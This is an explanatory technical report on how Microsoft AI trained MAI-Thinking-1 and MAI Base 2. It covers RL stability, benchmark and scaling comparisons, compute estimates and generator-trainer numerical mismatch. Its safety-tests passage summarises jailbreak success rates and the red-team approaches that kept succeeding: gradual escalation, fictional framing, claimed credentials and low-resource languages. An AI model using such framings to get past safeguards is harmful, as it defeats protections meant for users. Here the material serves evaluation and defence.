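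About a million rollouts were enough for the new model to match the old one. Using many more brought little benefit and risked making the new model explore too little once reinforcement learning resumed. Including very early rollouts hurt performance, but using only rollouts from the final checkpoint also gave weaker results, possibly because they were too similar to one another. Surprisingly, including rollouts with wrong final answers made little difference. Microsoft AI left them out anyway because it had more than enough correct ones.

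In the mixture-of-experts design, the router can end up sending too many tokens to the same few experts during reinforcement learning, because the text covers a narrower range than in pre-training. Training can include a penalty for this imbalance, but a strong penalty during reinforcement learning interfered with the model's progress. Microsoft AI made the penalty 1,000 times stronger during self-distillation than during reinforcement learning, and found that the better balance lasted into the next run.

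Microsoft AI also reduced the mismatch itself by using bf16, a 16-bit number format, in both the generator and the trainer during reinforcement learning. Lower-precision formats had produced larger discrepancies and less stable training. The trainer also reuses the generator's choice of experts for each token, because a tiny difference in the router's calculation could otherwise send the token to a different expert.

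Microsoft AI says at the start of its chapter on reinforcement learning that its improvements "eliminate" the mismatch, but its later, more detailed account describes only substantially smaller gaps and less frequent restarts after a collapse. That is good progress for a first reasoning model. However, the size of the remaining gap matters a great deal in a run lasting months, and Microsoft AI did not quantify it.

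### What "log-linear" improvement means

Microsoft AI's main claim for the recipe is that it sustains "log-linear" improvement over thousands of steps. This means that every doubling of computation adds about the same number of points to the score:

score = a + b · log₂(computation)

Here a is the starting level and b is the gain per doubling. Microsoft AI presents its climbs as charts and states no value for b. For example, a score that rises from 20% to 80% while computation grows a hundredfold gains about nine points per doubling, since a hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings. Each further nine points takes more computation than the last. If every step uses the same amount, the next nine points take another 1,000 steps after the first 1,000, and another 4,000 after the first 4,000. The pattern must eventually break down, because no score can exceed 100%.

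The charted climb in maths and science included collapses and restarts, as well as changes to the software and algorithms and switches to newer base models. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better starting models and methods rather than from more reinforcement learning. The chart is good evidence that Microsoft AI could keep improving the model over a long period, but weaker evidence of how much improvement a given amount of extra computation will produce on MAI Base 2.

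Microsoft AI did publish the effect of one doubling, but it concerns the computation used to answer questions after training. Raising the model's output limit from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens increased its score on AIME 2025 from 95.0% to 97.0% and on AIME 2026 from 93.6% to 94.5%. Its score on GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, stayed at 84.2%. Most answers probably never reached the lower limit, so the amount of text the model wrote would have increased much less than the limit did.

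Microsoft AI also did not give the total number of tokens used in reinforcement learning. The 150 billion tokens in its table of training phases belong to the second part of mid-training, which taught the model to handle longer documents. The batch size, at most 12,000 rollouts per step, allows a rough estimate. If rollouts averaged 10,000 tokens and training ran for 5,000 steps, both of which are assumptions, reinforcement learning would train on 600 billion tokens, or 2% of the 30 trillion in pre-training. This estimate leaves out rollouts discarded by the filters. Still, reinforcement learning probably used far fewer training tokens than pre-training did. It also provides less feedback per token, because a rollout of 100,000 tokens may receive only one score.

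### What "no distillation" covers

According to the technical report, Microsoft AI trained the model "without distillation from third-party models". *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Microsoft AI's launch post for all seven models released that day, omits the qualifier and claims "zero distillation". Taken literally, that is wrong, because Microsoft AI used self-distillation to get the model through its collapses and also merged the three specialists by distillation. Huang calls this an asterisk on the claim.

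The claim is also narrower than "no synthetic data", as Bouchard points out. Microsoft AI chose not to use text from language models in pre-training and tried to remove it from the material it collected, though some may have remained. In later stages it used AI-written instructions, artificial tool-use environments and AI judges. The technical report does not name most of the models used for this. If some came from other companies, they influenced which problems the model was trained on and which answers earned points, though that would still not be distillation in the usual sense.

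Microsoft AI took GRPO, the starting prompt and the excluded-token technique from DeepSeek's publications, and it used the open-source software SGLang. Most developers borrow in this way, and there is nothing improper about it. "From scratch" therefore describes where the model's abilities came from, while the ideas behind its training are shared across the field.

Huang finds Microsoft AI's technical case against distillation plausible but unproven, because the company mostly asserts, rather than measures, that learned abilities are easier to steer. Microsoft AI reports no direct test, such as training two versions of the same model, only one of them on a stronger model's reasoning, and comparing how they respond to further training. It does show that a developer can reach a competitive level without a teacher model, which matters most for Microsoft's independence.

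*Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* makes a different complaint, noting that the company promised fully attributable data but still drew heavily on the web, like everyone else. Microsoft AI says that its crawler follows websites' instructions about automated access. It declines to publish a full list of datasets and suppliers, citing privacy, legal, safety and competitive reasons, so outsiders cannot check how clean the data is.

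### Results

MAI-Thinking-1 was strongest in competition maths and weakest in long command-line tasks. The scores below are percentages. Microsoft AI tested its own model and took the other models' scores from their developers, so the conditions may differ. A dash means Microsoft AI listed no score.

| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
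|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 97.0 | 95.6 | 99.8 | – | – | – |
| AIME 2026 (maths) | 94.5 | – | – | – | 96.4 | – |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 84.2 | 89.9 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 90.5 | 90.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (competition code) | 87.7 | – | – | – | 89.6 | 93.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software fixes) | 73.5 | 79.6 | 80.8 | – | 80.2 | 80.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 52.8 | – | 53.4 | 57.7 | 58.6 | 55.4 |
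| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 46.0 | 59.1 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 66.7 | 67.9 |

The two results that Microsoft promoted most are both close. AIME 2025 has 30 questions, and MAI-Thinking-1's lead over Sonnet 4.6 is less than half a question. On SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 tasks, MAI-Thinking-1 finished about four tasks behind Opus 4.6. Microsoft AI's announcement called the two "toe-to-toe", which is fair, but Opus 4.6 was the lowest-scoring of the five rivals with a listed score on this test, so MAI-Thinking-1 finished behind all five.

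Microsoft AI claims more broadly that MAI-Thinking-1 is among the strongest models of its size. But Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, scored higher on every test for which Microsoft AI listed both models, and Kimi K2, the base model in the same family, is almost the same size as MAI-Base-1. Microsoft AI also wrote that MAI-Thinking-1 "does not lead the field".

Microsoft AI attributes the Terminal-Bench result to the lack of training tasks aimed at that kind of work. Bouchard accepts this and expects the next version to improve quickly with direct training. The explanation is reasonable, although Microsoft AI also ignored the benchmark's time limits when testing its own model, which could only have helped the score.

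Microsoft AI also reported a weak result on MRCR, a test of finding and copying passages in very long texts. The model scored 60%, against 95% for the best models. A much smaller model in the same family scored above 90% after training on just 1,000 examples of the task. Microsoft AI concluded that a model could easily be trained to do well on the test without improving more broadly, and stopped giving it priority.

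In blind comparisons on 1,276 tasks, human raters preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Sonnet 4.6 in 49% of cases and Sonnet in 45%. They preferred Opus 4.6 to MAI-Thinking-1 by 52% to 43%. The average preference over Sonnet was 0.07 on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, with a margin of error of 0.06, which Bouchard calls basically a tie. The model's advantage came from style and conciseness, with no measurable lead in accuracy or in following instructions.

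When *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* appeared, nobody had published independent evaluations, and the model was available only in a private preview. Microsoft had opened a public preview by 12 August.

### Safety tests

Microsoft AI used about 9,500 prompts to test the model's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. Simple disguises, such as a standard template around a harmful request, worked 4.4% of the time. Attacks that combined several techniques worked 17.6% of the time, and attacks that adapted to the model's replies worked 26.8% of the time. The figures for Opus 4.6 were 3.0%, 17.4% and 25.1%, so the two models were about equally resistant. The results for rival models include the effect of their providers' safety filters.

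Human red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, also worked through more than 2,170 scenarios, each lasting five to ten turns of conversation. The same few approaches kept succeeding, including building up gradually from an innocent request, presenting the request as fiction, and claiming professional credentials. Microsoft AI used these findings in further training. Between the versions before the fixes and the final candidate, the attackers' success rate fell by roughly 22% across the company's priority categories. It fell by about 44% for jailbreaks and 20% for attacks involving mental health. These are relative reductions, so without the starting rates it is unclear how many attacks still worked.

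In a separate round of testing, Microsoft's company-wide AI Red Team and outside contractors found that the model reliably refused harmful requests in English but would answer the same requests in languages such as Yoruba, Khmer and Burmese. Additional training closed much of the gap in those languages, though Microsoft AI says that less common ones still need work.

The tests had some large omissions. Structured tests of whether the model could give someone dangerous capabilities were out of scope for this release. Tool use was also out of scope in the internal red-teaming, even though one of the three specialist models had been trained specifically to run commands and change files on its own.

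## August to October 2026: the pre-training of MAI Base 2

Microsoft AI pre-trained MAI Base 2 over 38 days in August and September 2026, on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. It announced the model on 15 October in *Frontier Pre-training at Microsoft AI*. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*, the company plans to build its next generation of models on MAI Base 2.

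The new model has nearly three times as many parameters as MAI-Base-1, and a little over twice as many are active on each token.

| | MAI-Base-1 | MAI Base 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Active parameters | 35 billion | 80 billion |
| Pre-training tokens | 30 trillion | 50 trillion |
| Tokens per active parameter | about 860 | 625 |
| Data | text, including code | text and images (18% of tokens) |
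| Layers with experts | every second layer | every layer |
| Optimiser | AdamW | Muon |
| GPUs | 8,192 GB200s | 16,000 GB200s |
| Duration | about 18 days (estimate) | 38 days |
| Operations (estimate) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^25 |

Microsoft AI trained both models on far more tokens than it would have used to reach the same accuracy with the least training computation. It runs most of its architecture experiments at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, which it considers close to the most efficient use of computation, and its main runs at 500 to 1,000. Training a smaller model for longer takes more computation, but the finished model takes less to run. That matters a great deal for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates millions of attempts.

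### How much computation the run took

The usual estimate of the arithmetic in a pre-training run is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens. When a token passes forward through the network, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to compute the gradients takes about twice as much, which makes six operations in all. Inactive experts add nothing to the sum.

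For MAI Base 2, 6 × 80 billion × 50 trillion is 2.4 × 10^25 operations. The same calculation gives 6.3 × 10^24 for MAI-Base-1, so the second run used about 3.8 times as many operations.

The run used 16,000 GPUs for 38 days, or about 5.25 × 10^10 GPU-seconds (14.6 million GPU-hours). Dividing the total useful operations by the GPU-seconds gives an average of about 4.6 × 10^14 operations per second for each GPU. Nvidia's stated peak for the GB200 is 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the run used about 18% of the peak.

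That is an ordinary figure for a model of this kind. Microsoft AI reported about 20% for MAI-Base-1, and *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) reports 21.5% for Marin 535B-A23B, an openly documented mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters. The estimate assumes that all 16,000 GPUs worked on the run for the full 38 days and that the model processed all 50 trillion tokens. It also leaves out the arithmetic for comparing tokens with one another, which the 20% figure includes. If the chips ran at 20% while they were working, interruptions would have taken up about 9% of the time. Microsoft's figures for size, data, hardware and duration are therefore consistent.

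The table's 18-day figure for MAI-Base-1 comes from the same calculation in reverse, with 8,192 GPUs running at 20% of their peak and no interruptions.

Memory is a separate problem, and it does depend on the total parameter count. Wojdyla explains that a standard training setup needs 16 bytes per parameter to store the weight, a more precise copy of it, its gradient, and the optimiser's running averages. For 2.8 trillion parameters, that is about 45 terabytes. A B200, the type of GPU in a GB200 system, has 185 gibibytes available, so it would take at least 226 of them just to hold these values, before any text is processed. Muon keeps one running average instead of two, which would lower the minimum to about 170 GPUs.

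### The data

Microsoft trained MAI Base 2 on images from the start, and images made up 18% of its training tokens, or about 9 trillion. Models usually process an image by cutting it into small patches and turning each patch into a list of numbers, like those that represent words, so that images and text can appear in the same sequence. Developers can also add images after a model has learned from text alone, which is cheaper but leaves the model less time to learn how the two relate. MAI-Base-1 was pre-trained only on text, which came from web pages, PDFs, books, journals and public code.

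The other 41 trillion tokens are more than Microsoft AI had for the first model. After the company removed duplicates, the corpus for MAI-Base-1 held 29.2 trillion tokens, including 8.1 trillion of general multilingual text that the company hardly used. To reach 41 trillion, it had to find new material, keep more of what it had, or repeat some of it more often.

The first run already repeated much of its data. Code made up 54.6% of the training tokens, and the average piece of code appeared just over twice. High-quality maths, with only about 300 billion tokens available, appeared more than five times. The run used only about half of the available general web text. Microsoft AI limits any dataset to eight repetitions, because a model trained on the same text too often starts to memorise it instead of learning from it.

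Microsoft AI changed its data filtering for MAI Base 2. The earlier system, built for MAI-Base-1, first extracted the text from each web page and removed menus, footers and other repeated material. This step is hard because many standard tools lose mathematical notation and code, the content Microsoft AI most wants. For Wikipedia, the company found that training on the raw markup worked better than training on cleaned-up text, even though the markup is about three times as long.

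Several rounds of deduplication follow. The first removes exact copies. Another removes documents that are at least 80% similar, and another large families of pages that sites generate from one template, such as online calculators. In the last round, Microsoft AI finds clusters of documents that were written independently but say much the same thing, and keeps only a few from each. Standard programming exercises are a typical case, since thousands of students have submitted nearly identical solutions.

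Trained classifiers then sort what is left by topic, quality and educational level. For the more valuable sources, a language model decides which passages to keep. It can delete text but can't add any, so none of its own writing enters the corpus. (To find documents with similar meanings, Microsoft AI used a small model from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba.)

The data's cutoff date also varied by source. For MAI-Base-1, public code was included up to June 2025, web pages up to September 2025, PDFs up to December 2025, and books and journals up to March 2026. A single "knowledge cutoff" would therefore be misleading, since the training data could include a book from early 2026 but not the code of a programming library released the previous summer.

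### The scaling ladder

Trying each idea on a full-size model would take too much compute, so Microsoft AI tests ideas on a scaling ladder, a series of smaller models that all have the same proportions. In the ladder for MAI-Base-1, the number of layers determined almost everything else about a model. The smallest had 12 layers and 365 million active parameters, and the largest had 78 layers and 35.6 billion. Training the smallest on 100 tokens per active parameter takes about 8 × 10^19 operations, roughly 1/78,000 of the full run.

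The team trains several sizes of the current design and fits a curve through the results:

L = A × C^(−α) + E

L is the model's error on text it has not seen, and C is the amount of computation used in training. E is the error that would remain no matter how much computation was used, because text is never fully predictable. A sets the size of the error that training can remove, and α sets how quickly that error falls as C increases.

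The team then trains models of the same sizes with one change, such as a different optimiser or a new dataset. For each new model, it uses the curve to find how much computation the old design would have needed to reach the same error. The efficiency gain is that amount divided by the computation the new model used. A gain of 1.3 means that the old design would have needed 30% more computation. If the gain holds or grows from one size to the next, the team adds the change to the baseline and repeats the process.

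One of these experiments varied the number of experts while keeping eight active. Going from 256 to 512 experts gave an efficiency gain of about 1.19, and going from 256 to 1,024 gave about 1.35. Microsoft AI chose 512 for MAI-Base-1 because more experts would have made the model harder to train and run. Efficiency rose with sparsity in these results, and MAI Base 2 is sparser overall than MAI-Base-1, with 2.9% of its parameters active instead of 3.6%.

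The error L is an average over nearly 40 private tests. Each measures how well the model predicts a particular kind of text, such as Microsoft's internal code or worked solutions to graduate-level problems that the company commissioned. Coding has half the weight, science and maths have 17.5% each, general knowledge has 10% and other languages have 5%. Microsoft AI prefers these tests to exam questions at this stage because a base model may have learned an answer and still fail to give it in the right format. Prediction tests also take much less compute, since the model doesn't have to generate any text.

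The method depends on results from small models holding for large ones, and Microsoft AI found a case where they didn't. While working on an earlier generation, it compared a code-heavy data mixture with one heavy in science and maths. Small models trained on the science-heavy mixture were better at predicting scientific text. The team then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture, for about 20 trillion tokens. The science-heavy mixture led at first, but the code-heavy one overtook it about halfway through, even on science.

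The likely cause was two sources of good but highly repetitive scientific text, which made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and only 0.3% of the other. A small model could still learn from the repetition, but Microsoft AI hypothesizes that a larger one soon ran out of new things to learn. By the formula above, each of those two runs took about 2.8 × 10^24 operations, so together they used nearly as much computation as MAI-Base-1. Microsoft AI now also checks how a mixture's advantage changes with scale, and it saw no more reversals when it scaled up its final candidates for MAI-Base-1. But that scale-up used only about 2.8 times more computation than the main search, and the jump to a full run is much larger.

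### Changes to the architecture

The most visible change is that MAI Base 2 has experts in every layer. MAI-Base-1 alternated expert layers with ordinary ones because of hardware constraints. In ladder experiments, a design with experts in every layer, including one expert per layer that processed every token, was slightly more efficient per operation, with a gain of 1.03. But its gain in training time was 0.82, so it took about 22% longer to reach the same error.

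Expert layers are slow partly because each token has to be sent to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts and back. If one expert receives far more tokens than the rest, the other GPUs may have to wait. Each expert also handles only a small share of the tokens, and GPUs work best on large blocks of arithmetic. For MAI-Base-1, Microsoft AI spread the 512 experts over groups of 64 GPUs, eight to each GPU, and kept each group inside one rack, where the connections are fastest. It also compressed each token's data to about half its size before sending it.

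For MAI Base 2, the company changed how it uses memory and divides work between experts. According to Le Monde Informatique, this raised the expert layers' use of the chips' capacity from 24% to 35%, which made it practical to put experts in every layer. The same work then takes about 31% less time. Faster expert layers help both designs, but they help the one with more expert layers more, so the improvement quite plausibly reversed the earlier result.

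Some developers give each expert a fixed capacity and drop the excess when a popular expert is assigned too many tokens. Wojdyla reports that Marin's run dropped 3.4% of its assignments of tokens to experts to gain speed. Microsoft AI also tried this, but it processed every token from the third version of its first model onwards because it had found that dropping tokens could change the results of its experiments on how best to balance the experts.

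The second major change was the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Microsoft AI replaced AdamW, which trained MAI-Base-1, with Muon to make training more stable and efficient. AdamW adjusts the step for each weight separately, based on that weight's recent gradients. Muon computes the update for a whole matrix of weights together and evens it out so that a few directions don't dominate it. Muon needs the whole matrix at once, but a model of this size is spread over many GPUs, so the team had to adapt it to limit the data that the GPUs exchange.

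Many of these choices are becoming standard. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes a model that finished its pre-training on 5 November with a version of Muon, experts in every layer, two experts that process every token, and the same twofold compression. Like MAI-Base-1, it mixes global attention, which relates each token to all earlier ones, with local attention, which looks back only a short way and takes much less computation. MAI-Base-1 has five local layers for each global one and looks back 512 tokens in the local ones, while Marin has three and looks back 2,048. Marin's run used roughly 2.5 × 10^24 operations, about a tenth as many as MAI Base 2's. Microsoft AI's advantage over such a project, if it has one, probably comes more from its data and the engineering needed to make the same ideas work at ten times the scale than from secret ideas.

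### The gain over MAI-Base-1

Microsoft AI measured MAI Base 2 as 6.3 to 12.7 times as compute-efficient as MAI-Base-1, depending on the test. If the company defined efficiency as it had in June, the old recipe would have needed between 1.5 × 10^26 and 3.0 × 10^26 operations to match the new model's results, or 24 to 48 times as many as the MAI-Base-1 run used.

This is a surprisingly large jump for one generation. During the development of MAI-Base-1, the changes from the second version to the fifth and last raised efficiency by a factor of 1.69. The two numbers may not measure the same thing, because Microsoft AI compiled the earlier one to track changes to the model and its infrastructure, while the later one may also include the effect of better data. That effect can be large, since a model learns to predict code or physics much faster if its training text contains more good code or physics.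 The gain may well be real, but it would be a mistake to credit all of it to the architecture and Muon.

Microsoft used the more efficient recipe partly to cut the cost of training and partly to train a larger model. The run therefore took about four times as many GPU-hours as the first.

### The comparison with DeepSeek

The claim that drew the most attention was that MAI Base 2 needs far less computation than DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, the base model behind the strongest version of DeepSeek's V4. Microsoft AI put the saving at between 4.2 and 12.3 times, depending on the test. The company also reported that MAI Base 2 did better on its held-out tests than every open-weight base model it tried, including models from the Chinese families Kimi, Qwen and MiMo. (An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download.)

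Microsoft AI ran the comparison itself, on text it had kept out of its own training data. Using private text avoids a problem with public tests, which leak onto the web and from there into training data. Microsoft AI found copies of nearly every public benchmark on GitHub. But outsiders can't repeat a comparison on texts they don't have, and held-out text can still favor one model. The tests in Microsoft AI's June comparison included the source code of YOLO, the company's own training software. A model that has learned from a lot of code in a similar style may predict that code well without being better at programming.

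The June results are some reassurance that Microsoft AI didn't design its tests to favour its own model. It compared six base models on code, general questions, science and maths, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro came first on all four, ahead of MAI-Base-1. The measure was bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to reconstruct each byte of the text from the model's predictions, so lower is better. This measure fairly compares models that divide text into different tokens. On code, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.2401 and MAI-Base-1 0.2441.

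DeepSeek's lead ranged from 1.0% to 1.7%, and gaps of this size are typical between leading base models. The factor of twelve comes from converting this small difference in error into a difference in computation, and the result depends heavily on the curve. For illustration, suppose that one model's removable error, the part above E, is 20% lower than another's. The weaker model would need 4.4 times as much computation to catch up if α is 0.15, and 9.3 times as much if α is 0.10. An error in the estimate of E has a similar effect, because E determines how much of the measured error counts as removable.

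The claim is that Microsoft's recipe could reach DeepSeek's level with a quarter to a twelfth of the operations. Microsoft probably still used more computation in total than DeepSeek and got a better model, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and would have needed about 82 trillion tokens of pre-training to match the computation used for MAI Base 2. A saving in operations also doesn't necessarily reduce cost by the same proportion, since two designs can use the same number of operations and take very different amounts of time, as the experiments with expert layers showed.

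The start-up Magic made a similar comparison in September in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*. It measured bits per byte on held-out text, fitted a scaling law and calculated a saving of well over tenfold against the same DeepSeek model. Taken at face value, this would mean that Microsoft's result was good but not unique. It could also mean that a company can easily get such multiples when it chooses the test text and fits the curve itself. Either way, DeepSeek's model is a rather weak baseline for a company that wants to be at the frontier. Magic also notes that the base models behind Claude, Gemini and GPT aren't openly available, which is why almost everyone compares their models with the same few open ones.

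### The comparison with OpenAI

Microsoft, unusually, has private access to OpenAI's technology, and Suleyman used it to compare the two companies' models. On the day of the announcement, he told a staff meeting that Microsoft now had a stronger base model than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and had trained it with a quarter of the computation. 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Business Insider, adds that Microsoft had privately tested its model against several of OpenAI's, including the one behind GPT-5.6, code-named Spud. The tests measured how well the models understand and predict patterns in information.

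If the claim about computation is right, OpenAI used roughly 10^26 operations to train its model. Suleyman based the comparison on technical information that Microsoft holds about OpenAI's models, so hardly anyone outside the two companies can check it. He also told staff that the new model needed a twelfth of DeepSeek's computation, which is the most favourable result in the published range.

Ehsan (2026) writes in *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's* that the market "barely flinched". Investors' muted reaction is weak evidence about the model's quality, since a better base model earns nothing until Microsoft turns it into a product.

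A more public comparison followed in November. On the 22nd, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that leading developers should all report how well their base models predict text, and agree on limits that they would not pass until safety monitoring had caught up. OpenAI published its own results as log-perplexity, which is the average error described earlier, so lower is again better. Suleyman replied the same day with a score for MAI Base 2 on OpenAI's test set. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*, gives the figures:

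| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| MAI Base 2 | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI's newest models | below 0.8 | above 45% |

(The last column assumes natural logarithms and is a geometric mean, so it gives a rough idea of what the scores mean.)

MAI Base 2 is clearly ahead of GPT-4 on this test and behind OpenAI's newest models. It trails the newest ones by at least 0.019, about a quarter of the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Suleyman described the score as "in the same ballpark" as that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, though in October he had said that Microsoft's model was better. Both statements can be true, because the October tests used different text and a model may do better on one kind of text than another. Still, the weaker claim is the safer description of the model, since it refers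 to a published score on a rival's test.

A good prediction score also doesn't guarantee a good reasoning model. While developing MAI-Base-1, Microsoft AI found that the model did better after reinforcement learning if the size of its training steps fell only to a tenth of their peak by the end of pre-training, instead of the more usual hundredth. It chose the setting for this reason, not to improve the base model's own score. MAI Base 2 began reinforcement learning with Rocket that autumn, and Microsoft AI has announced that it is already preparing MAI Base 3.

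## 2025 to November 2026: why small numerical differences spoil long training runs

Reinforcement learning on MAI Base 2 faces a problem that hardly arises in pre-training. The numerical mismatch between generator and trainer is usually tiny, but over a long run it can ruin the model. Microsoft says it built Rocket partly to keep the two programs consistent. Most public knowledge of the problem comes from other researchers, who found it in widely used software in 2025. By November 2026, they could eliminate it on some large models with modest overhead.

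### Why the same weights give different probabilities

Computers store most numbers only approximately, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Zhang and colleagues at Google give an example in bf16, the standard format in AI training, which keeps two or three significant digits. Between 2 and 4, neighbouring bf16 values are 0.015625 apart. If a computer adds half that spacing, 0.0078125, to 2, its rule for ties rounds the result back to 2. Adding 0.0078125 a second time gives 2 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.015625, and adding that to 2 gives 2.015625.

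A language model adds up an enormous number of products for every token, and the fastest order for adding them depends on the job. According to vLLM (2025), the project behind a popular open-source text generator, code for small batches of text usually computes each sum all at once, while training code splits the work to keep more of the chip busy. Pre-training mostly avoids the resulting numerical differences because it runs the same code at a fixed batch size.

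Even a single program can give different results for the same input. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that AI services can answer the same question differently even when they always pick the most probable token. The main reason is that the number of other requests on the server varies, which changes the order in which numbers are added. In reinforcement learning, the generator's batch shrinks as rollouts finish, so the probability it records for a token can depend on how many other rollouts were still running.

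The generator and trainer also divide the model among GPUs differently. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) explains that the trainer needs memory for gradients and the optimiser's data, while the generator needs it for a cache of earlier tokens. Different divisions produce different partial sums, and so different rounding errors. To save memory and time, the generator may also use weights quantised to a smaller number format, such as 8 bits, while the trainer usually keeps at least 16 bits.

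Most of the resulting gaps are tiny, but Yao, Liu and colleagues found some enormous ones in 2025. They loaded the same parameters into standard generating and training software, and for certain tokens the generator gave a probability of 1 while the trainer gave 0. Liu, who is a principal researcher at Microsoft Research, titled a summary of the findings *Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training*. Training is "off-policy" when the model learns from attempts that a different model made. Developers who thought they were training a model on its own attempts were actually training it on those of a slightly different model.

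### Why mixture-of-experts models suffer more

A tiny rounding difference usually stays tiny in an ordinary network, but a mixture-of-experts model can turn it into a large one because the router either uses an expert or doesn't. Suppose the router picks the eight experts with the highest scores, and the eighth and ninth score 0.4102 and 0.4101. A difference of 0.0002 in the trainer's arithmetic can reverse their order, and the trainer then sends the token through an expert that the generator didn't use for it. That changes the layer's output, which makes later layers more likely to choose different experts too.

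The router makes so many choices that some are bound to be close. In a model with 60 expert layers, a rollout of 20,000 tokens requires 1.2 million choices. If one in 10,000 comes out differently in the trainer, the trainer uses the wrong set of experts 120 times. Each change can also affect the probabilities of later tokens, because the model uses earlier tokens to compute them. MAI Base 2 has experts in every layer, so these disagreements can occur in more places than in MAI-Base-1.

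### How small gaps grow over a rollout

The importance ratio for a whole rollout is the product of the ratios for its tokens. In logarithms, the gaps add up:

log r(rollout) = Σ [ log π(a | s) − log μ(a | s) ]

As before, π is the trainer's probability and μ is the one the generator recorded. The sum runs over every token in the rollout.

If the trainer's log-probability is 0.0005 higher than the generator's on each token of a 20,000-token rollout, its probability for each token is about 0.05% higher, which is negligible for a single token. But the log-probability differences add up to 10 over the whole rollout, so the ratio of the trainer's probability for the rollout to the generator's is e^10, or about 22,000.

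Random gaps do much less damage because they partly cancel out. If they are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.01, they are typically twenty times larger than the constant gap, but the standard deviation of the sum of 20,000 gaps is only 0.01 × √20,000, or about 1.41. The ratio then typically rises or falls by a factor of about four. Over 128,000 tokens, the final limit for MAI-Thinking-1, that factor would be about 36, while the constant gap would multiply the ratio by about 6 × 10^27.

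Even a factor of four wastes a lot of data, because a few rollouts would dominate the update if the trainer weighted each one by its ratio. With normally distributed gaps of this size, a group of 128 rollouts would provide about as much information as 17 equally weighted ones. Lambert therefore teaches that exact importance sampling, which weights each rollout by its full ratio, breaks down on long outputs.

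Many methods, including the one Microsoft AI used for MAI-Thinking-1, therefore apply a separate ratio to each token. This keeps the numbers manageable but corrects only part of the error. Each ratio accounts for how often the generator picks a token after the tokens before it, but not for how often the generator produces those earlier tokens.

### Weight lag and asynchronous training

The generator and trainer would usually disagree even with perfect arithmetic, because most large runs don't keep their weights in sync. In synchronous reinforcement learning, the two take turns, so the trainer can't begin until the last rollout is done. Some rollouts finish after 2,000 tokens, while others take 100,000. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing*, a survey of 16 open-source libraries, explains that a batch of long rollouts can take hours, during which the training GPUs sit idle.

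In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the generator puts finished rollouts in a queue and starts new ones while the trainer works. By the time the trainer reaches a rollout, it has already changed the weights that were used to generate that rollout. *Async Training & Partial Rollout*, the manual for the OpenRLHF library, says that a longer queue raises throughput but increases this lag.

Long rollouts make this harder. *Your RL Training Loop Is a Distributed Systems Problem* gives the example of a 30-minute rollout in a system that sends out new weights every 60 seconds. The generator can abandon the rollout, which wastes the work, or finish it with weights that are by then 30 versions old. It can also pause, load the new weights and continue, as OpenRLHF allows, but then the rollout contains tokens from several versions of the model.

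Developers accept these complications because asynchronous training is much faster. *Stable Asynchrony* puts the usual speedup at two to three times and describes the method as standard for most large runs. In its experiment with long tool-using rollouts, a lag of two updates let a model match the best synchronous accuracy in about 42 hours instead of 105. The time saved matters a great deal now that reinforcement learning uses so much computing power. Lambert reproduces estimates by SemiAnalysis that post-training, including reinforcement learning, takes 55% of the combined computing power of Anthropic and OpenAI in the last quarter of 2026, up from 5% in early 2024, while pre-training has fallen from 67% to 7%.

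A token's importance ratio therefore contains both kinds of disagreement. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* separates them into two factors:

r = (π_old / μ_old) × (π_new / π_old)

μ_old is the probability the generator recorded. π_old is the trainer's probability with those same old weights, so the first factor is the numerical mismatch. π_new is the trainer's probability with its current weights, so the second factor is the effect of weight lag. If the three probabilities are 0.40, 0.42 and 0.50, the mismatch contributes a factor of 1.05 and the lag about 1.19, for a total of 1.25.

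To calculate π_old, the trainer must run the old weights, which it has usually overwritten by the time the rollout arrives. Without π_old, it can calculate only the 1.25, not how much of it comes from rounding. A limit meant to stop the model changing too fast may then discard a token because of a numerical error, and a limit meant to catch numerical errors may discard one whose probability changed because the model learned. A developer can keep copies of old weights to calculate π_old, but this takes extra memory and computation.

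### Correcting the ratio

The first widely used remedy left the mismatch in place and adjusted the training for it. In *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, the formal paper on their 2025 finding, Yao and Liu's team proposed truncated importance sampling. The trainer multiplies each token's contribution by

min( π / μ, C )

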